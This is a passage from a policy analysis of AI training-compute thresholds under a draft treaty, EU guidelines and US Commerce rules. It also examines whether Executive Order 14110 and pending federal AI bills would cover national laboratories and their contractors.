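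Frontier's peak of about 15 exaflops is closer to Lux's than to El Capitan's. Dash and colleagues measured 32 percent utilisation on Frontier. If that held across the whole machine, a full run of their trillion-parameter model would take more than nine months.

### A year of simulation

A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ 64-bit operations per second, none of them for AI training, completes about 3×10²⁵ operations in a year (about 31.5 million seconds). If each counts as four 16-bit operations, the total is about 1.3×10²⁶, which exceeds every threshold in the first table.

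The draft treaty defines a training run as a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters". Commerce's definition covers any process by which a model "learns from data using computing power". A climate or weapons simulation fits neither definition, however large it is. The treaty's cluster thresholds depend on a machine's speed, not its use, so El Capitan would come under monitoring even if nobody ever trained a model on it.

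Simulation may count as training compute when its results become training data. Many scientific AI projects run a compute-intensive simulation thousands of times and train a network to imitate it. The European Commission's guidelines tell developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The detailed rule refers to "forward passes", the calculations a neural network makes to produce an output, so the drafters probably had AI-generated text in mind. On a broad reading, the general principle would still count a year of simulation toward the training compute of a model trained on the results. The guidelines exclude compute used to generate publicly accessible data, so a laboratory could avoid the problem by publishing its simulation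 results, though a weapons laboratory usually couldn't.

### Training inside a simulation

Researchers sometimes replace a slow part of a simulation, such as its treatment of turbulence, with a small neural network and keep training the network while the simulation runs. Suppose this training accounts for 1 percent of the year's work described above. It would take about 3×10²³ operations in a plain count, or 1.3×10²⁴ in 16-bit equivalents if the network also used 64-bit numbers. The draft treaty would require approval for training at the first figure and prohibit it at the second. The laboratory could probably avoid the prohibition by training the network in 16-bit arithmetic.

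The larger dispute would be about the other 99 percent. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to updating a model's parameters, with specific exclusions. That test includes the network's own arithmetic but leaves out most of the physics computation.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, makes it harder to separate training compute from simulation compute. A network might learn to control the plasma in a simulated fusion reactor, with each adjustment to the network depending on how the plasma behaved. Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning as a training run. An inspector could argue that the simulator is part of the process that optimises the network, while the laboratory could reply that the physics code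 optimises nothing. If the inspector won, the simulator's operations would count, and a very small network could have a training total of 10²⁶ operations. The treaty would let its technical body authorise exceptions for activities it considers safe, and a laboratory in this position would probably need one.

### Many small runs

Suppose a laboratory trains 200 small models with 9×10²¹ operations each, for a total of 1.8×10²⁴. If each model predicts the properties of a different material, the draft treaty treats them as 200 separate runs, all too small to need approval. If the laboratory is instead trying 200 settings to find the best version of one model, the work may be a "large-scale hyperparameter search", which the treaty counts as a single run. That run would be large enough to be banned. An inspector who saw only the machine's activity would have trouble telling the two projects apart.

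European developers don't have to count the compute used for experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them. If they combine the parameters of several trained models into one, they have to add up the compute used to train all of them.

A developer can also split one long run into several. The 2023 executive order applied to any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. Commerce's version in the Federal Register applied to a "training run" above that amount and had no rule for adding runs together. A developer could stop at 9×10²⁵, save the model and start a second run from the saved copy, then argue that neither run had crossed the threshold. Restarting from saved copies is normal on a shared supercomputer, because the operators usually limit how long a job can last. A regulator would have to define a run by the model it produces, since almost no single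 scheduled job would exceed the limit. The European rule avoids the problem by counting cumulative compute. The draft treaty's limit on further training applies to each run, and its definitions do not add successive rounds together, although each round above 10²² would still need approval.

### Fine-tuning a company's model

A laboratory that adapts a company's model can benefit from a very large amount of earlier training while using little compute itself. Fine-tuning a model with 400 billion active parameters on 10 billion tokens of scientific text would take about 2.4×10²² operations, which El Capitan could perform in under half an hour. It is an open question whether the laboratory's total also includes the compute used in the company's original training run.

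For a fine-tuned model, Epoch AI includes the compute used to train the original model in its total and lists the fine-tuning compute separately. The Commerce Department proposed to count fine-tuning as training, but its reporting threshold applied to a single run, so a laboratory that fine-tuned an existing model would apparently have had to report only if its own work exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

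Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 10²⁶ operations, that limit is 3.3×10²⁵. AI companies usually keep their totals secret, so if the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the figure, the guidelines set the limit for a model in the systemic-risk class at a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3×10²⁴. A laboratory modifying the 10²⁶ model would then face a limit ten times lower than if it knew the total. The smallest block of time for sale on Lux provides roughly 4×10²⁴ operations, so one customer could exceed that lower limit.

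The draft treaty is stricter still, because it treats any training on a model that predates the agreement as post-training and bans such runs above 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because many powerful models are already free to download. They consider it feasible to stop people from making large modifications to these models, but not from using them. The 400-billion-parameter example would need approval, and training on four times as much text would bring it close to the ban.

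### Science models and "broad data"

Commerce intended its reports to cover "dual-use foundation models", a term whose definition required broad training data, tens of billions of parameters, usefulness across many contexts and strong performance at tasks that threaten security or public health. A weather model trained on atmospheric measurements would fail several of these requirements. But the operative clause in the Federal Register required notice of "any AI model training run" above 10²⁶ operations, and the definition of an AI model was wide enough to include a weather model. Under the literal wording, a laboratory would have to notify Commerce of a weather run above that threshold and then answer questions written for a different kind of system.

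The proposal doesn't define "broad data." Text from the whole internet clearly qualifies, while readings from one type of sensor clearly don't. A national laboratory building a general scientific assistant would want to train it on physics papers, computer code, chemical structures and laboratory notes, which fall somewhere in between. The biological threshold has a similar weakness because it applied to models trained on "primarily" biological sequences. A model trained on a large genetic database and an even larger body of text could instead be subject to the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher.

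The European Commission decides whether its rules cover a model by looking at what the model can produce and how many kinds of task it can do well. Its guidelines give the example of a weather or physics model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which is outside the rules because it cannot generate language, images or video. A speech-transcription system trained with the same number of operations generates text but is exempt if it does nothing else competently. The case for exempting a scientific language model would be weaker. The 7-billion-parameter AuroraGPT model, at about 8×10²² operations, is just below the European figure of 10²³, and a quarter more training text would put it above.

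The draft treaty makes no general distinction between broad and narrow models. It calls its own definition of AI "possibly too broad" and says the definition would need refining to exclude obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers. AuroraGPT's training would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, while the GenSLMs gene models, trained with 1.6×10²¹ FLOP, would be free of the treaty's limits. If the main concern is pathogens, a rule based on compute alone puts the stricter controls on the wrong model.

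### Better algorithms and fixed thresholds

Software progress lets a developer train an equally capable model with less compute, or a more capable one with the same compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as a shift in the whole curve that relates compute to capability. Better filtering of training data is one improvement that shifts it. A threshold stays at the same number of operations while the models just below it become more capable.

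One older estimate is that algorithmic progress is worth a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train in October 2023 would need about 5×10²⁴ by December 2026, which is below both the American and the European thresholds.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took under 10²⁶ operations, which showed that frontier models could already fall below a threshold set at that level. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also predicted that as AI makes researchers more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run, even if it did not limit its own pace. IT之家 reports that McCandlish said relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside regulation.

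The statement applies to most of the models, but the exceptions may include the strongest. In a reply to backslashN, who noted that the totals include reinforcement learning, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir_Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took about 3×10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could reproduce it with about 10²⁶. These are an outsider's estimates, but they suggest that a threshold of 10²⁶ still covers some of the top models and may not for long.

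Replacing compute with another measure isn't straightforward. Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms but, as Kaplan points out, not the reinforcement learning that comes later. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model. Kaplan also warned that developers could make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost.

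Regulators can instead change the threshold, but the direction depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a fixed level of ability becomes harder to track as algorithms improve. That threshold would rise if the leading companies used more compute. A threshold meant to keep dangerous abilities out of reach has to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues take this second approach, setting their ban slightly below the 3×10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, to leave a margin for progress. They would also restrict research on better algorithms. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limits immediately, for thirty days, if waiting posed a security risk.

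### Mid-sized public machines

Raising the threshold would leave machines such as Frontier and Lux further outside the rules, while lowering it would soon bring them in. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes the whole of El Capitan more than two months, but a run of 10²⁵, the figure Anthropic now recommends, takes a week. Lux could reach 10²⁵ in a month, or in two months using only the half of the machine set aside for the Genesis Mission.

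A public laboratory would still have trouble matching what Anthropic achieves with the same number of operations. The final run accounts for only part of the compute used to develop a frontier model. According to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's article, compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies also use it for experiments and synthetic data. Much of that experimental work does not count under the European rule. A laboratory with one busy supercomputer could find time for the final run more easily than for the experiments that made it efficient.

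Better algorithms may also help less on smaller runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. This is somewhat reassuring about small university clusters, but less so about El Capitan or Lux, because the benefit depends on the size of the run, and a slower machine can do a run of the same size by running longer.

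Secrecy is therefore a large part of what keeps a mid-sized public machine from training a frontier model, and publication could remove that barrier. According to backslashN, Plan A, a proposed framework for international agreement, assumes that governments could safely publish algorithmic advances because they would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. Scientific clusters may now be among those large enough to do so.

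The old American cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second was far too high to identify the machines capable of large training runs. El Capitan falls below it but could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 66 days. To identify every machine that could reach 10²⁵ operations within 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, a regulator would need a threshold of about 3.2×10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly a thirtieth of the old one. Lux, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan would all be above it.

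## Executive Order 14110 and its reporting duties for companies

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, created a reporting duty based on training compute. The duty applied to companies developing large general-purpose models and to anyone in the private sector with a very large computing cluster. Federal agencies had no matching duty to report their own training. The order also directed the Energy Department to build tools for testing AI models and to help build new models on the department's own computers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

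### The wording of section 4.2

Section 4.2(a) of the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duties. One duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models, the order's term for general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk. These companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights (the numbers that training produces), how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Because intent to develop a model was enough to trigger the duty, a company would have had to report before training began.

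The cluster duty applied to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster. They had to report its location and total computing power. This wording covered organisations such as universities and charities, which the model duty seemed to leave out because they are not ordinarily called companies.

The order probably did not require the Energy Department to report its supercomputers, though someone could argue that it did because a federal department is an "entity" in ordinary speech. Section 3 defined "agency", and the drafters used that word or an official's title whenever they wanted part of the government to act. The only official mentioned in Section 4.2(a) was the commerce secretary, who was to collect the reports. The section also required companies to report to "the Federal Government", which would be an odd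 phrase if some of those reporting were part of it.

The order required the Commerce Department to consult the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence before setting the reporting thresholds. Until Commerce set them, the order's own figures applied. The Energy Department, which owns the largest civilian government supercomputers, therefore had a say in which clusters were reportable, though it apparently had no duty to report any.

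The reporting duties of the laboratories' contractors were less clear, partly because the order used the verb "possess". The government owns the computers at Los Alamos, but the staff of Triad, the laboratory's contractor, control them day to day. Lawyers often treat physical control as possession, regardless of who the owner is. If the order had said "own" instead, Triad could easily have answered that it did not own the computers.

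In a separate part of section 4.2, the Biden administration told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. The legal basis for this duty was a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Under such rules, Commerce might have learned of a foreign public institute that trained a model on rented American chips, but it would not have learned of an American laboratory that trained the same model on its own machine.

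### A law for surveying industry

A president usually needs a statute to impose duties on private companies. For the order's reporting duties, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed at the start of the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950, Before Passage of P.L. 113-172* describes it as a broad set of powers "to influence domestic industry in the interest of national defense". The best-known powers let a president put military orders ahead of civilian ones. Section 705 lets the president demand information, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, and it now expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

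The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office in the Commerce Department, carries out these studies. It usually asks manufacturers about their workforce, suppliers, finances and research, often at the request of the military or NASA. Commerce also made the bureau responsible for the AI reports, and its proposed rule would have added a new section to the regulations on industrial surveys.

The bureau therefore had to justify a safety policy in terms of military supply. In the Federal Register it argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software would want to build advanced models into their products. The government, it said, needed to know how many American companies could supply such models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It asked about biological weapons because, it said, the defence industry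 had to prepare for an adversary's use of the same technology. This reasoning treats the government as a customer surveying its suppliers, which gives it no obvious reason to include the government's own laboratories, even if the safety concerns behind the order apply equally to them.

Section 705 allows the president to demand information from "any person", so the Act's definition of "person" limits who a rule based on that section can cover. The definition has changed since the U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), which included "the United States or any agency thereof" and every other government, but exempted governments from punishment. President Truman could therefore have used the Act to demand a report from the Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw the nuclear laboratories, but he could not have had it fined for refusing.

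The current definition no longer contains that wording. In the U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2025), a compilation that includes amendments up to December 2023, the definition lists individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations and other organised groups, then "any State or local government or agency thereof", but does not mention the United States. The amendment notes in Chan Robles' *Title VII*, an unofficial online copy of an older edition of the law, date the new definition to October 1992 and record no earlier change.

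Congress rewrote the whole list of definitions that year and could have omitted federal agencies carelessly, but it kept state and local governments, which suggests that someone considered which governments to include. Because the word "includes" leaves the list open, a lawyer for Commerce could argue that federal agencies still belong in it, but that argument would have to overcome both the deletion and the courts' general presumption that "person" does not mean the federal government. Commerce probably could not have used the Act to compel a report from another department.

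Biden did not need the Defense Production Act to require reports from federal agencies. The Constitution lets a president require written opinions from the heads of executive departments, and much of the order consists of instructions to them. One instruction required some agencies to report on their computing resources for the National AI Research Resource, a planned shared research service. The National Science Foundation was to choose the agencies, and each would have 45 days to report the computing, data and software it could contribute. The aim was to give outside researchers access to the machines, so agencies did not have to describe any models they planned to train. Biden could have added a sentence telling the energy secretary to file the same notices as OpenAI or Google, but he did not.

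### The survey and the proposed rule

The bureau sent its first mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. The survey went only to companies that the bureau had identified as developing or planning to develop models of the relevant kind.

On 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed replacing this one-off survey with a permanent reporting duty. Developers would have had to file notices without being asked, by the 15th of January, April, July and October. Each notice would have covered the following six months.

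A developer planning a run of more than 10²⁶ operations for September 2025 would have had to tell the bureau by 15 April, because that notice covered everything planned up to 15 October. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. The developer would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything still unclear. It could have started training whatever its answers, since the bureau had no power to refuse permission. If it planned no further large runs, it would still have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters.

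The penalties for failing to report came from the Defense Production Act. Anyone who wilfully fails to provide information required under the Act faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A court can also order a person to comply and punish refusal as contempt. The fine is negligible for a company that can afford a training run of this size, but the prospect of prison would probably concern its executives. The attorney general controls all litigation under the Act. If a laboratory contractor had refused to report because the Energy Department told it not to, the attorney general would have had to decide whether to prosecute the contractor for following another department's instructions.

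The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and described them all as "well-resourced technology companies". It expected new respondents to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reporting, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

The estimate included no national laboratories, which is only weak evidence that the bureau thought the rule exempted them. The figure comes from an analysis of the burden on small businesses, which agencies normally have to do for new regulations, so the officials who wrote it were looking for small firms. The bureau could also have left the laboratories out without considering their legal status, because none of their known training runs came near 10²⁶ operations and their machines arguably fell short of the cluster threshold.

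### Whether a laboratory's contractor had to report

The order had applied the model duty to "companies" and the cluster duty to a longer list of parties. The proposed rule applied both to every "covered U.S. person", which included American citizens, permanent residents, any individual located in the country, and any entity "organized under the laws of the United States" or of a jurisdiction within it. The Act allowed Commerce to question "any person", so the bureau could legally go beyond the order's wording.

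The bureau also defined "company" broadly. The term "may encompass academic institutions, research centers" and other organised groups, not only commercial bodies. This definition, which could be read to include national laboratories, had little effect because the clause that imposed the reporting duty used "covered U.S. person" instead.

| Text | Companies and other private bodies | State and local government | Federal agencies |
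|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, 1950 | Included | Included, but exempt from punishment | Included, but exempt from punishment |
| Defense Production Act since 1992 | Included | Included | Not mentioned |
| Executive order, model duty | Companies only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Executive order, cluster duty | Included | Not mentioned, though "entities" is broad | Not mentioned, though "entities" is broad |
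| Proposed rule, both duties | Included | Probably included | Not mentioned, probably excluded |

Triad seems to fit the proposed rule's definition because it is a limited liability company organized under state law, as are the contractors that run Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne. The definition also had no exception for public institutions such as the Regents of the University of California, the state body that runs Berkeley Lab. Read literally, it might even include the Energy Department, which is "organized" under federal law in the sense that Congress created it by statute. But a regulation cannot cover more than its authorizing statute allows, and the Act has probably not covered federal departments since 1992.

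The proposed rule also covered activities that a contractor might carry out. A covered person had to report "conducting" a training run above the threshold, or "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large cluster. At Los Alamos, Triad's employees would start and supervise the run. The proposed text contained no exemption for government contractors, government-owned machines or work on national security.

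Other federal definitions support this reading. The Defense Production Act defines a "defense contractor" as any person who contracts with the United States to provide materials, critical technology or services for the national defence, and a company that runs a nuclear weapons laboratory fits that description well. *Person*, an entry in the Department of Energy's online glossary, defines the term to cover corporations "including operations of government-owned contractor-operated facilities". The rest of the entry closely follows the definition in the Paperwork Reduction Act, as it appears in Justia's *1996 US Code* (1996). That law governs how agencies collect information from the public, and the bureau planned to collect its AI reports under its procedures. The department thus treats its contractors as separate "persons" in at least some contexts, although the glossary does not interpret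 the AI rule.

Triad's best defence would have been section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which requires the president to issue regulations ensuring that officials use the information power only when "no adequate and authoritative data are available from any Federal or other responsible agency". The Energy Department pays for Triad's work, owns the machine and can inspect its records, so Triad could have told the bureau to ask the department first. The bureau might have replied that the department had no record of red-team results or of how Triad protected the weights, but Triad's argument looks strong for the basic facts of a training run. The 1950 Act, which counted federal agencies as "persons", contained the same restriction, so Congress evidently expected officials to consult the government's own files before compelling anyone to answer.

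Developers were to send their notices to an ordinary Commerce email address, which would have caused a practical problem for classified models. The bureau promised to keep the contents confidential, and the Act makes it a crime to disclose protected information without authority. These measures protect trade secrets but do not replace the rules on classified information, and nobody at Los Alamos could lawfully have emailed the plan for a classified model. The proposed section had no separate procedure for such plans. The drafters may not have considered that a weapons laboratory might have to report, or they may have meant to arrange the details later.

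Based on the text alone, the proposed rule would probably have covered a contractor that carried out a large enough training run, although Commerce might have had to seek the information from the Energy Department first. The bureau invited comments on every part of the proposal until 11 October 2024, but its specific questions concerned the quarterly schedule, the storage of sensitive data and the thresholds, not contractors. A laboratory or company could have raised the issue in a comment, but only the bureau could settle it, by changing the text or by explaining it when it issued the final rule. It had done neither when the order was revoked.

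### Rules for the agencies' own AI

The order dealt with federal agencies mainly as users of AI. Section 10.1 required the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue guidance within 150 days. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum safety practices when its use of AI affected people's rights or safety. These practices included checking data quality, monitoring systems after their introduction and letting people appeal to a human. OMB also had to recommend how to apply the practices to systems that agencies bought. The order itself discouraged agencies from imposing general bans on generative AI.

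These safeguards were aimed at cases such as a benefits office rejecting a claim or a police force misidentifying a suspect. They depended on how an agency used a system and had no compute threshold. An agency could in principle have trained a model with 10²⁷ operations and kept it in a laboratory without having to follow the practices for uses that affect the public. Agencies also had to publish annual lists of their AI uses, but these lists were unlikely to reveal a model that was not yet in use.

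Even this guidance did not apply to AI that formed part of a national security system, meaning a government information system used for intelligence, military or classified work. The order also excluded such AI from the red-teaming guidelines. Instead, it gave officials 270 days to draft a national security memorandum on the subject. The memorandum was to guide the military and intelligence agencies on "continued adoption" of AI, with risk-management practices for uses that might affect people's rights or safety, and to address adversaries' use of AI. The order did not require the memorandum to set a compute threshold or to make agencies notify Commerce of their AI training.

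The order treated the Energy Department as both an evaluator and a builder of models. Section 4.1(b) required the energy secretary to develop tools to test whether a model's outputs might help someone with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or with attacks on infrastructure and energy supplies. The secretary could do this work only to guard against those threats. The department was well suited to it because few people outside the weapons laboratories can judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is accurate, and even fewer are allowed to discuss it.

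In section 5.2(g), part of the order's provisions on innovation, the Biden administration told the energy secretary to seek partners who would use the department's computers to build foundation models for science, energy and national security. The secretary also had to open an office to coordinate AI across the 17 national laboratories. The department would thus test other developers' models while building its own, which no outside body had a clear duty to test. In practice, the department's evaluators could also examine a laboratory's model, and the department had good reasons to find a dangerous flaw before anyone else did, but an internal test is a different safeguard from a report to another department.

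Like most executive orders, the order ended with a clause that gave no one the right to enforce it in court against the United States, so an outsider could not have used it to force an agency to do more. A disagreement between Commerce and Energy could have gone to the new White House AI Council, which included both secretaries, and ultimately to the president.

The Office of Management and Budget issued its main AI memorandum in March 2024 and a second one, on buying AI, that October. In January 2025 Trump told the office to revise them, and in April it replaced both. The new memoranda kept the chief AI officers and a set of minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. Like the originals, they exclude national security systems, and they regulate how agencies use AI but do not limit how much compute agencies may use for training.

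Biden signed the national security memorandum on 24 October 2024. An accompanying framework prohibited certain military and intelligence uses of AI and required extra checks on others. Revoking the 2023 order did not automatically cancel the memorandum, which was a separate presidential document. But on the day Trump revoked the order, he also told his national security adviser to review every Biden-era national security memorandum and recommend which to rescind. A president can withdraw such a document without a vote in Congress and, if the decision is classified, without telling the public.

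### After the revocation

The order was revoked on 20 January 2025, a little over three months after the comment period closed. This removed the instruction to collect AI reports before the proposed rule was final, so the quarterly notices never became compulsory. The bureau had cited the order as part of its legal authority, along with the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order that delegated the Act's powers to Commerce.

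The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information while it is in effect and for two years afterwards, and the government still uses it. In October 2026 the Trump administration planned to use funding under the Act to increase oil refining, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. The following month the Pentagon and the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on the obstacles to industrial 3D printing, and Newsroom America lists the announcement among its stories on the Act. Trump's June 2026 order on AI relies on voluntary access to new models rather than compulsory reports. If a president wanted compulsory reports again, Commerce could probably restart them without a new law, but it would need another way to obtain reports from federal agencies.

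## Whether current federal bills reach government developers

Congress has not replaced the reporting duties that ended with the 2023 order. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported dozens of bills in the two chambers to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. Five federal proposals from 2025 and 2026 would control how developers train or release the most capable models, but none had become law by early December 2026. Two of them define "developer" in detail. Both definitions would probably cover the company that runs a national laboratory, but not the department that owns it or an agency that trains a model with its own staff.

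The oldest of the five, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have the Energy Department test very large models. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. In June 2026, six House members led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft on AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, the same six introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would put a regulator in the Commerce Department. Trahan has since published a revised version that Obernolte has not formally joined, so some of the July wording may have changed.

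The other three are the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a ban on superintelligence. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and, according to Targeted News Service, a draft text on 2 December. Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a bill that would outlaw superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules.

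### The presumption about "person"

Many statutes place duties on a "person", and American courts presume that this word excludes the federal government. The Supreme Court explained the presumption in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). The company Return Mail had accused the Postal Service of infringing its patent on a method of handling undeliverable mail. A 2011 law allowed "a person" accused of infringement to ask the Patent Office to review the patent. The Postal Service did so, and the office cancelled the relevant claims. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, holding that a federal agency was not a "person" under the law and so had no right to ask for the review.

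The majority relied partly on the Dictionary Act, which supplies default definitions for federal statutes. Its definition of "person" lists individuals, companies, associations and similar bodies, but no government. Congress can depart from the default, and courts look for evidence of that in a law's text or context. Other parts of patent law use "person" in ways that include the government, which gave the Postal Service some support, but the majority found the usage too mixed to prove anything. The dissenting judges thought the context was clear enough, since patent owners can sue the government for infringement and Congress created the review to help those accused of it.

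In *Return Mail*, the agency was claiming a right, but the Court has also applied the presumption that "person" excludes the government when an agency faced liability. In 2004, it held that the Postal Service was not a separate "person" that could be sued under antitrust law. However, in *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Court held that a law under which "no person" could intercept and disclose a telephone call applied to federal agents investigating smugglers. A prohibition may therefore reach an individual official even if it does not reach the agency.

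None of this helps a laboratory contractor much. Triad, which runs Los Alamos, is a private company, and companies are "persons" by default. The Supreme Court held in *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), a case about a marketing firm that sent text messages for the Navy, that contractors do not automatically share the government's immunity from suit. Triad would have to show that its contract or the AI statute exempted its work from the rule.

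### Triggers, permissions and penalties

The table's entries for the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act are based on accounts by Jacobs's office and by Hashim and colleagues. The entries for the superintelligence ban are based on its sponsors' summary. A dash marks a detail missing from these sources.

| Bill | Trigger | What needs permission | Who has the duty | Exception for government | Penalties |
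|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10²⁶ operations, any AI system | Release, unless the developer takes part in Energy Department testing | A "person" | None | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | More than 10²⁶ operations, general-purpose model | Nothing in advance, though large developers must register; Commerce can halt training, release or internal use in an emergency | An "entity" operating in commerce | "Catastrophic risk" excludes lawful federal activity | Usually up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day and ten years in prison for breaking an emergency order |
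| SAFE AI Act, draft | Frontier models | Government tests come before internal or outside use; Commerce can block release | "Frontier labs" | – | Civil penalties, plus liability for a model's unintended actions |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Release | – | – | – |
| Superintelligence ban | Human-level ability across a broad range of tasks, or the ability to disempower humanity | No permission available; other advanced development pauses until rules exist | A "person or entity" | None mentioned | "Corporate death penalty"; up to 20 years in prison |

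No national laboratory is known to have trained a model with anything near 10²⁶ operations, and the two bills that use this threshold would make it hard to lower. Under the July FRONTIER text, the regulator could only raise the threshold, even though it would have to consider advances in algorithms. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

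A laboratory is more likely to come under these bills by adapting a company's model than by training its own. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the threshold, and it sets no minimum for the compute used in the modification. If Argonne's contractor took a model that a company had trained with 2×10²⁶ operations and retrained it heavily on chemistry data, the contractor could become a covered developer after a few hours of work on Aurora. The FRONTIER text is less clear. It counts both the original run and later fine-tuning toward the threshold for a frontier model, but it defines a developer as someone who "trained, or initiated the training of" a model that used enough compute. A laboratory could argue that the company, not the laboratory, had trained the model.

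The bills also differ on specialised models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would cover a weather model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the FRONTIER Act would not, because it covers only models with broad training data and general uses.

### Who counts as a developer

The Hawley–Blumenthal definition covers a "person that designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a large system, which includes starting a training run. At Los Alamos, Triad's staff would do the designing and coding, and the Energy Department might own the result. Both would be developers if not for the presumption that "person" excludes the federal government, which leaves only Triad. Someone arguing that the department is also covered could point to the bill's purpose, which is to give Congress evidence about dangerous systems, including any that approach superintelligence. A system at a federal laboratory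 would be just as informative as one at a company. But that argument would probably fail, because the bill refers separately to the "United States Government" and gives it no duty to submit its own models.

The FRONTIER Act's main definition uses "entity" rather than "person". The Dictionary Act does not define "entity", and in everyday English a government department is one. But the rest of the July text suggests that the drafters were thinking of businesses. They sorted developers by gross revenue and required large ones to name anyone who owned 5 percent or more of a private firm. They also named the government explicitly in a clause restricting any "department, agency, officer, or employee of the United States, including the President", but included nothing like that in the definition of a developer. A court would probably conclude that the bill covers Triad but not the Energy Department.

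Jacobs's office presents the SAFE AI Act as a set of rules for "frontier labs", and Jacobs speaks of companies that "write their own rules". If the final text places its duties on a "person", it will cover contractors but probably not agencies. If it uses "company", even some contractors could object to being covered, such as the Regents of the University of California, a public body that runs Berkeley Lab. The sponsors, who Beyer says are still seeking comments on the text, could settle the matter by stating that "developer" includes federal agencies and anyone who trains a model for them. The MONITOR Act raises the same drafting question, but its licence applies to release and would matter little to an agency that did not release its model.

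Sanders and Casar would bar any "person or entity" from developing superintelligence. Since companies are already "persons" under the Dictionary Act, a lawyer could argue that "entity" must cover something else, most obviously government agencies. But the penalties suggest that the drafters used "person" for human beings and "entity" for firms. Persons face prison, while entities face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving a company. An agency has no corporate charter for a court to revoke, but its scientists are human beings, and after *Nardone* they could not safely assume that the ban excludes them.

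The sponsors compare their prison terms to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act, which contains that ban, explicitly covers the government by defining "person" to include government agencies other than the Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons work later passed to the Energy Department. The ban therefore applied to nearly everyone except the agency Congress had assigned to build the bombs. A superintelligence law on the same pattern could leave the Energy Department as the only lawful developer. Sanders and Casar presumably do not want this, because their new agency would supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence.

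### Commerce and revenue

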